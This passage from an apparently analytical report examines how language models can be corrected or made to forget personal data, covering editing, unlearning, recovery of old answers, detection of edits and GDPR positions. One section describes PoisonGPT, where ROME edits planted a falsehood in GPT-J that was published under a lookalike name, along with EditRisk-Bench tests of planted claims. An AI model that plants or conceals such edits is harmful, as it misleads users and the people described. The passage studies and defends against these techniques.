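| Fact | Arve Hjalmar Holmen is not a murderer | Good, but the new value has to be "nothing" |
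| Time | Cristiano Ronaldo played for Juventus in 2019, not Real Madrid | Good for outdated facts, weaker when the answer depends on the year |
| Role | Weber reported on the fraud and did not commit it | Partial: one edit for each claim about the event |
| Relation | Celina Euchner interviewed the rapper Kontra K and is not married to him | Partial: the relation is wrong, not the value |
| Identity | The actor Michael Jordan was born in Santa Ana, another Michael Jordan in Brooklyn | Bad: one name needs two values |
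| Context | "Alice is gay" meant that she was cheerful, in an old text | Bad: the words are right and their meaning is wrong |
| Inference | Nothing is known about Bob's character, so he should not be called cruel | Bad: there is no true value to store |

The method is best suited to correcting a wrong place or a simple factual error, which agrees with Magnussen and Böhme's view of which errors removal can fix. Their example involving time is harder to correct than it looks, because the key comes from Ronaldo's name and not from the year. An edit that makes his club in 2019 Juventus could also change the model's answer for 2017.

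Weber's case falls in the middle. Her part in the trial can be written as one fact, but the trial is an event with several people and outcomes. Ren and colleagues tested edits to whole events and found that most weight-editing methods did badly even after a single edit. Retrieval did best in nearly all settings, probably because a retrieved paragraph can state who did what.

When the model confuses two people with the same name, editing one person's birthplace can make the other's wrong. To correct an unfair inference about Bob's character, the operator could store "unknown", but the model might still call him ruthless or cold when asked in different words. Magnussen and Böhme suggest changing the model's general behaviour instead, for instance by penalising wrong answers about people more heavily in training, or by training the model to decline questions about people who are not famous.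 The second option would protect Weber from the accusation but, like a name block, would also hide her work.

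## Does the old information leave traces, and can outsiders tell that a model was changed?

Suppose an operator edits a model so that it describes the invented journalist Anna Weber as a reporter on the harbour fraud, and no longer as someone convicted of it. The old claim could then be gone in three senses:

- The model no longer makes the claim when someone asks the usual question.
- The model no longer makes it under varied questioning, with other wordings, languages and follow-up questions.
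- Nobody can recover the claim from the weights, even with full access to them.

A database record has a known location, so once the operator has removed it there and from the backups, normally no query returns it and a thief who copies the whole database won't find it. But a language model can stop making a claim in ordinary use while its weights still allow someone to reconstruct it. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, point out that data protection rests on the assumption that data are either deleted or not, which fits such models badly.

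Removing information from a model is equivalent to deleting a record only if nobody can recover the information from the weights. The result then doesn't depend on which questions people ask or who runs the model. But a model whose training data never mentioned Weber might still guess from her name that she speaks German, so the fair requirement is that people can learn no more about her from the weights than they could from those of a model trained without her data.

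### How much survives

*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) is the best-known early test. It used editing methods such as ROME to delete single facts from models such as GPT-J, and counted a deletion as failed if an attacker could produce 20 candidate answers that included the old one. Attackers with access to the weights succeeded 38% of the time, because traces of the answer remained in the activations of intermediate layers. Attackers who could only question the model succeeded 29% of the time.

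Allowing 20 guesses is reasonable for an email address, since a harasser can write to all 20 addresses. But for a fact with few likely values, such as a native language, 20 guesses will often include the right one by chance.

Patil and colleagues then extended the deletion to the intermediate activations, which cut the 38% to 2.4%. This protection worked less well against tests it was not designed for. Their defence against questioning worked only when the edit was so aggressive that it damaged other knowledge.

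Newer studies have recovered more of the old information. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it. In their account, the edited layer produces a very strong signal for the new answer, and attention in later layers concentrates on that signal. In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, they made the old answer more probable than the new one again for 68–82% of the edits in their test set. Suppression would also explain why edits often fail to change related facts.

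Baser, Yeo and colleagues reported similar results for five editing methods, including AlphaEdit, in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (November 2026). Their technique restored the original top answer for an average of 80% of edited facts across three models. A version that works through ordinary text input restored 49%, although preparing it required access to the weights. They caution that these results do not prove that the old fact is intact in any particular part of the model. The technique also raised the share of facts that unedited models answered correctly from 36% to 55%, so ordinary answers understate what even an unedited model has learned.

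Unlearning has the same weakness. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) tested six editing and unlearning methods on models with public weights. Without needing the original model for comparison, they found the old answer among the top five guesses 74.5% of the time. Fine-tuning hid old answers better, but its side effects on related facts were 5.2 times as large. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* likewise finds that an unlearned model's original behaviour is easy to restore.

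Much of this evidence comes from CounterFact, where the old answer is a true and often well-documented fact. A detail that a model learned from a single news article may survive less well. If the model invented the claim, only a tendency to invent it again may survive. The editing results also come from models with at most 8 billion weights. Still, an operator who edits a model with public weights has no good grounds for telling someone that their information is gone. Outsiders are less likely to recover the information if they can use the model only through a product, but the risk returns if the weights leak or other companies hold copies.

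### When the change points to the person

An edit can draw attention to the person it is meant to protect. Someone who downloads a large model can't easily find the sensitive facts among everything else it has learned. If they also have the version from before the edit, comparing the two greatly narrows the search. ROME and related methods calculate the change from the key for the person's name, so the change contains information that can help identify that person.

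In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared a model's weights before and after editing, using a list of candidates that included the right names. In batches of 10 to 100 edits, they correctly identified 93–100% of the people and things whose facts had changed. With only the probabilities that the two versions gave to the next word, they identified 43–98%, and generally a smaller share in larger batches. An operator could therefore gain some protection by releasing many corrections together, but hardly any against people who have both sets of weights.

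They could often recover the old answer too. For batches of 100 MEMIT edits, the old answer was among their top 20 guesses in 74–81% of CounterFact cases and 42–65% of cases from a second dataset.

Unlearning methods leave traces as well:

- Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, could tell with over 90% accuracy that a model had undergone unlearning, even from its answers to unrelated questions. Larger models were easier to detect.
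- Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, identified which examples the operator had removed with up to 99% accuracy.
- *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* reports that even full retraining can expose the removed data if the earlier model is still available. In some cases, having both versions doubled the success rate of extraction.

The last result counts against treating retraining as the ideal form of deletion, because comparing a retrained model with its predecessor can reveal Weber's data even if the retrained model contains nothing about her.

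Even a highly accurate test may not give an outsider a reliable list of everyone who complained. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, point out that even a low rate of false alarms can make many of the flags wrong when deleted records are rare. Suppose a test flags 99% of the deleted records and 1% of the others, and 100 people out of a million have asked for deletion. The test would flag about 10,100 people, only 99 of them correctly. The danger is greater for someone already under suspicion, such as a politician whose opponents want to know whether a particular accusation was removed.

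Sun and colleagues propose a defence called subspace camouflage. The operator mixes the keys of real but unrelated subjects into the calculation, so that the change points towards these decoys but still has the intended effect on the edited facts. In a test with 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B without the defence, the edited subjects had an average rank of 51 on the list of suspects, close to the best possible average for 100 subjects. A fairly strong defence moved the average rank to 394, and the edits worked as well as before. At a still higher strength, AlphaEdit's success rate fell to 46%.

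The model's answers about the decoys get worse as the protection gets stronger. If the decoys are people, the operator protects one person by making the model less accurate about others who made no request. An outsider might also wrongly conclude that a decoy had something to hide. Sun and colleagues have not tested the defence over long sequences of edits, where the damage could accumulate.

### What could the person or a regulator check?

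How much a check can establish depends on access:

| Access | What a tester can find out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Whether the claim still appears, and how often in the questions asked | Whether the operator changed the weights or only added a filter |
| The current weights | Whether traces of the old answer remain, and whether the fact shows signs of editing | Whether a better test would find more |
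| The weights before and after | How the change affected this person's data and everybody else's | Whether a better test would find more |

The person who complained usually has access only to the product. If the model repeats the claim even once, they know it hasn't been removed, but they can't prove that it has been removed however many answers omit it, because the model may still make the claim occasionally or in reply to a question nobody tried.

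*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) calls such checks the weakest form of assurance and says a meaningful audit requires access to the model's internals. A regulator would therefore need the weights to verify a claim of deletion. But *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing tools for analysing a model's internal representations do not define a test for a specific request.

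Regulators have no standard test to apply, as Graßhoff and colleagues confirm. Article 17 of the GDPR contains no method for testing a trained model, and comparing the model with a retrained one would be too expensive for a single complaint.

Researchers have also had trouble measuring forgetting. A common test is meant to distinguish deleted records from records the model never saw. Its score, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen deleted record ranks above a randomly chosen unseen one. A score of 0.5 means the test can't distinguish them, and many studies take this as evidence of forgetting.

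Gulati and Wunder applied this test to small models that they had retrained without the deleted records, so the scores should have been close to 0.5. On a collection of books, one model scored 0.12 and the other 0.26, so the test would have rejected a correct deletion. This was probably because the unseen books differed from the deleted ones in other ways. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the unseen books with books from the same source as the deleted ones, the score of 0.26 rose to 0.52.

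A badly damaged model can also score close to 0.5, just as it can pass TOFU's forgetting test. Gulati and Wunder therefore also require that the change mainly affects the deleted records and that the model still predicts other text well. None of the three approximate unlearning methods they tested met all the conditions. Gulati and Wunder chose the pass marks themselves, and their audit works only for data added in fine-tuning, where the tester knows exactly which records the operator used. Nobody could run it for a claim that arose in pretraining, as the one about Arve Hjalmar Holmen probably did.

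Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that an operator owes the person evidence of deletion, and propose measuring it as an average over the tokens of an answer:

*G* = average of [log *p*(token, original model) − log *p*(token, changed model)]

If a token's probability falls from 50% to 0.5%, it contributes 4.6 to *G*. A convincing deletion should give a high *G* for the person's data and a value near zero for everything else. None of eleven unlearning methods provided this evidence while also forgetting the data, keeping other knowledge and hiding which data the operator had removed. These aims conflict because a measurable difference that proves the deletion can also reveal to an outsider what was deleted.

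Tiwary and colleagues' method improves all four scores on average, but it drafts every answer with the original model and discards drafts that resemble the deleted data. The operator would have to keep running the model that contains the information, so the method acts more like a filter than a deletion. Calculating *G* also requires a copy of the original model, so an operator who destroys the old weights removes the information more thoroughly but can no longer prove it this way.

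### Edits that plant falsehoods

The methods that correct a statement about a person can also plant a false one. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin described using ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Their company, Mithril Security, put the edited model on the sharing platform Hugging Face under a name that differed by one letter from that of GPT-J's developer, EleutherAI. Hugging Face disabled the page after the company revealed what it had done.

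The edited model's score on ToxiGen, a standard benchmark for toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. That says little about whether the edit could be detected, because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of the moon landing. Mithril Security also had a product to promote, since it was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from. Still, a general benchmark is unlikely to reveal one false statement about one person.

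*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested planted falsehoods on three newer models with 7 or 8 billion weights. ROME made the models give the planted answer in 87–99% of cases. Mao and colleagues warn that such edits are hard to detect because the models' general abilities largely survive. But ROME's locality scores in their tests were only 41–50%, so someone who tested related facts would have a fair chance of noticing a problem.

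Detection has improved. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) showed that simple classifiers could tell edited facts from unedited ones using a model's activations and probabilities, but a tester had to know which facts to check. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed the need to know this for single ROME edits. They identified the planted answer from the edited weights alone at least 85% of the time on every model, and up to 99% on some. An investigator could recover the word "fraudster" this way, but not Weber's name. The test for changed facts in *The Tokens Remember* scored 84% on F1, which penalizes both missed edits and false alarms, but the tester still has to ask about the right fact.

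Youssef and colleagues could also undo many edits without knowing what had been changed. The original answer returned in 94% of cases on GPT-2 XL, 80% on Llama 3 and 63% on Qwen 2.5. This is useful for removing a planted accusation, but it would also restore an accusation that an operator had edited out.

A checksum, a short code computed from a file, can show whether a downloaded model matches the developer's official version. It would have exposed the PoisonGPT copy, but it can't reveal a false statement that the developer's staff put into the official version. An auditor who finds that somebody has edited what the model says about Weber would need the operator's records, or evidence about the trial, to know whether the edit corrected a falsehood or introduced one.

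## Does data protection law apply to the model or only to what it says?

Suppose an operator adds a filter that reliably blocks a model's false claim about the invented reporter Anna Weber. If only the model's answers are personal data, the filter may be enough, because the claim no longer reaches anyone. If the weights also contain personal data about Weber, her rights to erasure and correction extend to the weights, which the filter has not changed.

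Whether the weights are personal data also affects what the operator may do with the model. If they are not, a company can store, copy or publish them without any duty to Weber. If they are, every upload, download or transfer needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, as *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) points out. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

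### The case that models contain no personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, made the best-known case for the narrow view, that the law applies only to what a model says, in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). Its example is the name "Mia Müller", which a typical tokenizer splits into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model stores relations between tokens rather than the name itself, for example that "Mü" is followed more often by "ller" than by "he" (as in "Mühe", the German word for effort). The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to them. According to the HmbBfDI, tokens and the relations between them do not point to anyone in this way.

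Researchers have gotten models to reproduce personal details from their training data. The HmbBfDI doubts that this changes the legal position, because the court counts only legal ways of identifying someone that do not take disproportionate effort. Extraction takes expertise and money, requires the training data to check the results, and might be illegal in Germany.

On this view, people can demand access, correction and erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model inside it. The accuracy principle does not apply to the model either. Even if a developer trained a model unlawfully, another company could lawfully use it. The HmbBfDI cites Denmark's authority, which concluded in October 2023 that a model is like a statistical report because it results from processing personal data but contains none.

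The argument about tokens is weak because a model can link a whole name to a fact, even if a fragment such as "ller" identifies nobody. The Swiss law firm VISCHER, in *The right of access to large language models* (2024), compares a model to a JPEG image of a page of text, which people can read when they open it even though they can't find a letter in the pixel data. The Danish comparison to a statistical report has a similar problem because, as Nolte and colleagues note, nobody can type a name into such a report and get a biography.

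The argument about effort is better, but it holds only for some people. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Pesch (2025) observes that chatbot users can extract training data with prompts as simple as "Who is…". This is plainly true of famous people but much less true of private people, whose dates of birth and phone numbers testers rarely obtained.

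The HmbBfDI may no longer hold its original view. Pesch reports, citing two independent sources, that the authority explicitly abandoned it at a court hearing in Cologne. In *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), the authority also told Facebook and Instagram users that training data are "irrevocably incorporated" into models and that their influence cannot be removed. That statement doesn't strictly contradict the original view, because data can influence the weights without the weights being personal data.

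### How easily can someone get the data out?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the GDPR across countries, rejected a general exemption for models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Board says some models always contain personal data because their purpose is to provide it. Its examples are a model fine-tuned to imitate someone's voice and any model designed to answer questions about a specific person using personal data from its training.

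For other models, the EDPB accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even though no record of a person exists there. Such a model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person whose data went into the training:

- someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model;
- someone obtains such data by asking the model questions, deliberately or by accident.

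The controller has to supply the evidence for the assessment, which covers every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The assessment takes account of cost, time, available technology and who has access, so a public model may need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use.

The EDPB also wants authorities to consider direct access to the model. Direct access bypasses an output filter, so the filter is poor evidence that the model is anonymous.

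It is unclear whether a general chatbot like ChatGPT counts as "designed" to provide personal data, since it answers questions about named people but also writes code and translates letters. This may not matter much in practice, because the model fails the anonymity test anyway if people can easily get one politician's date of birth out of it and that date came from the training data.

A model can contain personal data about some people in its training text without containing data about all of them. Suppose the text mentions 10 million people and testers can extract facts about 50,000 of them. The model is not anonymous, but it may hold nothing retrievable about the other 9.95 million. VISCHER expects models to contain personal data about relatively few people, mainly those whose details appear very often in the training text. Weber could therefore establish that models can contain personal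 data and still have to show that this one contains data about her.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, considers in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) that large language models generally contain personal data, especially about public figures, so people's rights apply to the model as well as to the training data. But it accepts that an operator usually can't find everything a model has memorised about one person, so the operator may ask the person for prompts that reveal the data. The CNIL also warns that an answer may come from a web search or an attached database, which would not show that the model contains the data. It takes cost and difficulty into account when deciding what an operator must do, so an operator does not automatically have to remove all the personal data a model contains.

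### The same weights in different hands

In *Language models with and without personal data*, VISCHER argues that the same weights can be personal data for one company and not for another, a position between Hamburg's and the CNIL's. It describes the personal data in a model as pseudonymised, meaning that nobody can link them to a person without a key, and treats the prompt as the key. A company that uses a model only to translate its own documents has no reason to enter a prompt that would make this link, and any names in the translations come from the documents. OpenAI clearly processes personal data when ChatGPT uses the same model to answer questions about people.

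This reasoning makes sense for the translation company, but VISCHER also applies it to a website that offers models for download and does not run them. Nolte and colleagues would count hosting the model as processing if the model has memorised personal data. The EDPB's test seems to support them here, because it includes what other people are reasonably likely to do, and people download models to use them.

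Nolte and colleagues make four main arguments for treating such models as personal data. The first three are that the format of the information does not matter, that people can query a model about someone by name, and that a partly wrong detail can still identify someone. The fourth comes from an experiment in which they used MEMIT to change GPT-J's answer about the US president's last name from "Trump" to "Macron". They take this as proof that the model stores personal data that can be edited.

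Hase and colleagues found that edits can work in layers that did not produce the old answer, so the successful edit is weak evidence. The edit's failure is stronger evidence. When Nolte and colleagues asked about the president in another way, the edited model still answered "Trump", so the weights still held enough information to produce the old name.

Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, defends the focus on outputs in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. His argument is mostly practical. Models do not retrieve records as databases do, and a duty to correct them directly could require repeated, expensive retraining. An operator can instead check for an approved removal request before the product shows an answer about someone. Nolte and colleagues reply that a duty does not disappear because it is hard to fulfil. But they accept that some operators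 may be able to filter answers instead of removing data from the model, so the two sides disagree more about definitions than about remedies.

Christakis limits his argument to cases where one company runs both the model and the product. This limit matters because a developer that has published a model's weights can't add a filter to other people's copies. If the rule covered only outputs, Weber would then have to complain to each operator separately.

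### Can an invention be personal data?

So far the dispute has been about information that a model learned from its training data. As far as anyone knows, no training text accused Arve Hjalmar Holmen of murder. A model's claim that he committed murder can still be personal data, because the GDPR's definition does not require that somebody collected the information first. False claims can also be personal data, since the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected.

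Under Jansen's test, an invented statement counts as personal data if it looks factual, but not if it looks fictional. The answer about Holmen seems to qualify because it looked like a biography. If he had asked for a crime story with himself as the murderer, the same events would have looked like fiction.

The line between fact and fiction is harder to apply when a text mixes the two. A short story may contain someone's real address or illness, and those details should count as personal data even if the plot does not. It would be better to judge each statement separately. A general warning that answers may contain mistakes shouldn't make a biography count as fiction, because the user asked for facts and received what looked like facts.

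An alternative is to treat the crime story as personal data too, but not require it to be accurate. This would fit the draft guidance that the ICO, Britain's data protection authority, published in April 2024, which Christakis also discusses. Under the guidance, how accurate a system must be depends on its purpose, so a tool for creative writing can be less accurate than one people use to look things up. This approach seems safer for the person in the story, because the GDPR's other protections would still apply.

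There is more agreement that data protection law covers invented information in a model's answers than that it covers the weights. Even the HmbBfDI's 2024 paper recognises a right to correction when a chatbot produces false information about someone. VISCHER argues that invented data exist only in the output, which would mean that the model contains nothing for a person like Holmen to have erased.

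That is plausible for a claim that appears once in 50 answers and changes each time. It is less convincing if the model makes the same false claim almost every time. The weights then produce the invented conviction as reliably as a famous person's real date of birth, and a tester would struggle to tell the two apart. The EDPB recognises that people may be able to extract inaccurate personal data that a model has inferred statistically. But its anonymity test protects people whose data were used in training, and Pesch notes that a model can also invent claims about people who were not in the training data, for instance when a prompt contains information about them. The EDPB's opinion leaves their position unclear.

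The CNIL does not dismiss complaints about invented statements, though it distinguishes them from memorised data. It gives a false accusation of criminal conduct as an example of harm that may lead someone to object to the processing of their data, and it considers the risk to the person when deciding what response is proportionate.

### What courts and lawmakers have decided

The Cologne case did not settle whether weights are personal data. A consumer organisation had asked the court to stop Meta from training its AI on users' public posts, and the court refused an urgent injunction in May 2025. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the Hamburg authority, told Computer Weekly that a final ruling could still differ. Pesch criticises the court for relying on unsupported claims when it weighed the interests, and suspects it did not understand that Meta was training a general-purpose model.

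In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between two EU bodies, the Single Resolution Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the court affirmed that pseudonymised data can be personal data in some circumstances. The case was not about language models, but the ruling could matter for them if VISCHER's comparison is right.

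In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not have been personal data for a controller without reasonable means of identifying the person, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains in *The Digital Omnibus*. The proposed text, reproduced in the Council working document *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), would not have counted means of identification that are illegal or take disproportionate effort. The HmbBfDI had relied on the same idea in 2024. The change might have helped the translation company, but probably not a chatbot operator whose users type in people's names.

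EU governments rejected the new definition. The Council, which represents them, announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day that the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own position. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only once Parliament has agreed, so the existing definition still applies.

Another part of the Council's text could matter more to people who want erasure. According to noyb's response, *AI* (2026), a new Article 88bis would generally let companies rely on a legitimate interest when they process personal data "in the context of AI". noyb campaigns against the change. If its reading is right, a person would find it harder to get erasure on the ground that the processing was unlawful, even if the weights remained personal data. The person could still object to the processing, because the text refers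 to the existing right to object.

In Britain, the ICO's 2024 draft left open whether models contain personal data. Since January 2025, the California Consumer Privacy Act has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. However, the act's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person, so it would not help someone whose details a developer took from a news site.

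## Which methods could satisfy a request for erasure or correction?

If a model's weights contain personal data, the GDPR gives people rights over that data but doesn't specify how an operator should change the weights. The most detailed official guidance so far comes from the French data protection authority, the CNIL, and its English version dates from January 2026.

### What the French guidance asks of an operator

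A request may concern the training data, the model or both. The CNIL recommends that operators tell people how they interpreted a request and what they did in response. Otherwise, someone could hear that a company had deleted their data and not realise that it had deleted them only from the training data, and that the current model still gave the same answers.

The operator also has to find out what the model has learned about the person. The CNIL's recommendations amount to roughly this procedure:

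1. If the operator still has the training data, it looks for the person there. If not, it works out from the kind of data it used what the model may have memorised.
2. It puts a prepared set of prompts to the model, along with any prompts the person supplies. For example, the person could enter part of an article about themselves and see whether the model completes it.
3. If the model has memorised data about the person, the operator confirms this and gives examples of the answers. If it can neither find such data nor rule them out, it tells the person that the model may have memorised some.

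The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy once the operator has found the data, because it changes the model itself. The operator can handle requests together in a periodic retraining, but under the GDPR it must respond to each within one month, or within three if the requests are complex or numerous and it tells the person about the delay.

Few developers could retrain that often. Suppose a company releases a newly trained model every six months and finalizes the training data two months before each release. People would then wait between two and eight months for a model that reflects their request. If requests arrive evenly, only one in six would be met by a new model within three months. For the others, the CNIL suggests filtering the output until the next training.

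Filters can also be the long-term solution if retraining would be disproportionate, but the operator has to show that they work and that users can't get around them. The CNIL prefers general rules to a list of the people who have complained. Such rules detect personal data in an answer and replace them with a pseudonym. An operator who uses a list must keep it secure and check whether the filtered answers reveal who is on it, as ChatGPT's error messages revealed the blocked names.

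The general rules are meant for products that are not intended to produce personal data. A chatbot that replaced every name with "Person A" could not answer a question about the prime minister, so the operator of a general-purpose chatbot will probably need some kind of list.

The CNIL names neither model editing nor activation steering as a main technique. It describes machine unlearning as a promising field of research and leaves room for other effective methods. An operator could therefore respond with a weight edit, but would need good evidence that it works. Such evidence is hard to produce because edits work poorly when a question is reworded or asked in another language. The CNIL also warns that if the techniques improve, operators may have to grant requests they can now refuse, so a person whose request is refused for technical reasons can try again later.

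### Can a person insist on retraining?

In a passage of *Algorithms that forget* that Graßhoff and colleagues quote, Juliussen, Rui and Johansen (2023) argue that full retraining is the only unlearning method with a proven guarantee, and that a request for it therefore has a legal basis in Article 17. The CNIL disagrees, at least in part. It weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the cost and feasibility of the remedy, and allows an operator to refuse if retraining would be disproportionate. Brännvall and colleagues call it highly impractical to understand the right to erasure as a right to retraining.

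The wording of the GDPR supports Juliussen and colleagues better than one might expect. Article 17 has exceptions for free expression, legal claims and several other purposes, but none for cost. The CNIL makes cost relevant by treating erasure as essentially a consequence of the right to object. A controller can refuse an objection if it has compelling legitimate reasons, and the CNIL counts the company's freedom to conduct its business among the interests to be weighed. This reasoning works for someone who objects to otherwise lawful processing, but less well if the processing was unlawful from the start, because that is a separate ground for erasure and doesn't depend on an objection.

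There is a firmer legal basis for considering cost when someone requests correction rather than erasure, because the accuracy principle requires only reasonable steps. However, Article 16, which sets out the right to correction, does not repeat that limit.

The high cost of retraining is a better reason for delaying requests than for refusing them permanently, because many requests can share one training run. If a run costs €50 million, retraining for one person costs the full amount, but retraining for 10,000 people costs €5,000 each. If the company was going to train a new model anyway, the extra cost is mostly that of finding and removing the texts.

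Methods that avoid retraining a model from scratch might not count as erasure. The Leiden Law Blog calls it debatable whether approximate unlearning would meet the standard of "complete and permanent erasure" that some privacy laws envisage. In a 2025 presentation, *Data Subject Rights and Machine Learning Models*, Jensen thinks developers of large language models are unlikely to retrain from scratch for either erasure or correction. Jensen also describes further training as sometimes ineffective for removing information and often ineffective for replacing it. The experiments that recovered old answers after editing and unlearning support these doubts.

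Methods that take less compute can also harm other people. The accuracy principle protects everyone whose data the operator processes, so an edit that corrects one person's biography but introduces errors into that of someone with the same name may create a second breach. Graßhoff and colleagues add that unlearning can affect some groups more than others, which could conflict with the GDPR's fairness principle. They consider it unclear how far damage to the model would excuse an operator from complying.

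### When the operator cannot find the person

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that doesn't need to know whom its data are about doesn't have to keep or collect extra information merely to identify someone who makes a request. If the controller can show that it is unable to identify the person, the rights to access, correction and erasure don't apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. Article 12 requires the controller to help people exercise their rights and to prove any claim that it cannot identify them. It also sets the deadlines for responding.

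The CNIL accepts that an operator may be able to rely on Article 11 when it isn't obvious that a model contains someone's data. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading could become a loophole, letting an operator answer every request by saying that it cannot identify anybody among billions of weights.

They also read Article 11 as prohibiting controllers from processing extra information for this purpose, in which case testing a model for one person's data could itself be a breach. This reading seems too strict, because the article only removes any obligation to do so. Graßhoff and colleagues argue more convincingly that extracting one person's data can expose other people's data. For instance, a tester who asks for Anna Weber's address may get the address of someone else with that name.

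The loophole is small for someone who can show the operator a prompt and the false answer it produced. These identify the person and the statement, so the operator can hardly claim not to know what the request is about. The loophole is larger for someone who wants everything about them removed, including details that have not yet appeared in any answer.

According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), somebody asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all their personal data used in training. Dissatisfied with the response, they complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which transferred the case to Ireland. OpenAI explained that its training data are not indexed by person, and that it could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of the person.

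OpenAI found no instance of the complainant's email address. It promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The Commission gave the complainant a deadline to say if they were not satisfied, received no reply and treated the complaint as resolved. Nobody ruled on whether a search for one email address was enough. OpenAI's promise covers only future training, so models it had already trained would stay unchanged.

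An email address is an unusually good search term because it normally belongs to one person, unlike a name such as Anna Weber.

### Copies that nobody tracks

Other companies may already have copies of a model when its developer corrects it. Graßhoff and colleagues distinguish three situations:

| How the operator provides the model | Duty after a successful request |
|---|---|
| Only as an online service | Change the operator's own copy |
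| As a file, to selected companies | Inform each recipient under Article 19, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
| As a public download | For erasure, take reasonable steps under Article 17(2) to inform other controllers |

When an operator has shared a model with selected companies, the CNIL also expects it to give them the updated model and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it. When a model is available for public download, nobody has a complete list of recipients. Graßhoff and colleagues note that people had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times by March 2025.

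Article 17(2) applies only to erasure, so a developer that removes a true but private detail from a public model must try to tell others, but one that corrects a false claim that someone has a criminal conviction has no such duty towards unknown downloaders. This is strange, since the false claim may do more harm. The person it describes might do better to request erasure of the claim as well as correction.

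Many copies are also modified to make new models. A company may fine-tune a public model for customer service, and another may build a product from that version. Graßhoff and colleagues call such descendants "models in the dark", because a company typically knows little about companies more than one step away in the chain. Personal data in the original can pass to all of these models. A person who complains about the customer service model may not know which model it came from, and correcting that model does not change the original or its other descendants.

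Updating copies of a model is difficult even when their owners cooperate. Replacing the original file doesn't change models already fine-tuned from it, so each owner would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version. The files are also large, and Graßhoff and colleagues know of no established technique for reducing the amount of data sent.

A developer could in principle publish weight edits as small patches instead of releasing the whole model again. A ROME edit adds the product of one column and one row to a single matrix. For Llama 3 8B, the column and row together contain 18,432 numbers and take up about 37 kilobytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the whole model. But outsiders could use a patch to work out who had complained, and the patch might fail on fine-tuned copies, whose keys may have changed.

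### The wrong date of birth

In *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), noyb announced a complaint that tests how precise a correction has to be. ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for a public figure, and Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. noyb also objected that OpenAI did not disclose which data had led to the wrong date or where they came from.

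According to noyb's account, reported in Christakis's article for the IAPP, OpenAI said that it could prevent the wrong date from appearing only by blocking all information about Schrems. OpenAI argued that this would have violated its freedom to inform and the public's right to be informed, because he was a public figure.

This is a good argument against blocking Schrems's name, but his complaint was about one wrong date. People have an interest in reading about his work, but not in being given the wrong birthday. OpenAI's defence depends on its claim that it had no more precise tool, which is harder to defend now than in 2024. A date of birth is about the easiest kind of fact to edit or keep in a separate store, because it involves one person, one relation and one value. Christakis also expected that filters might become able to remove a single inaccurate detail about a public figure. However,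 the published tests of editing and correction stores used much smaller models than those behind ChatGPT.

The complaint has moved slowly. According to noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority attempted a settlement in May 2024 and concluded in September that the case was not Austria's alone to handle. The Irish authority passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The page listed no later steps and still described the case as pending 19 months after the filing. The Irish authority is also still handling the Holmen complaint.

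### What the main providers offer

OpenAI has a form for people who want to keep information about themselves out of ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone can use it, with or without an account, if they consider the information inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. They have to provide links to the relevant chats, detailed reasons and proof of identity.

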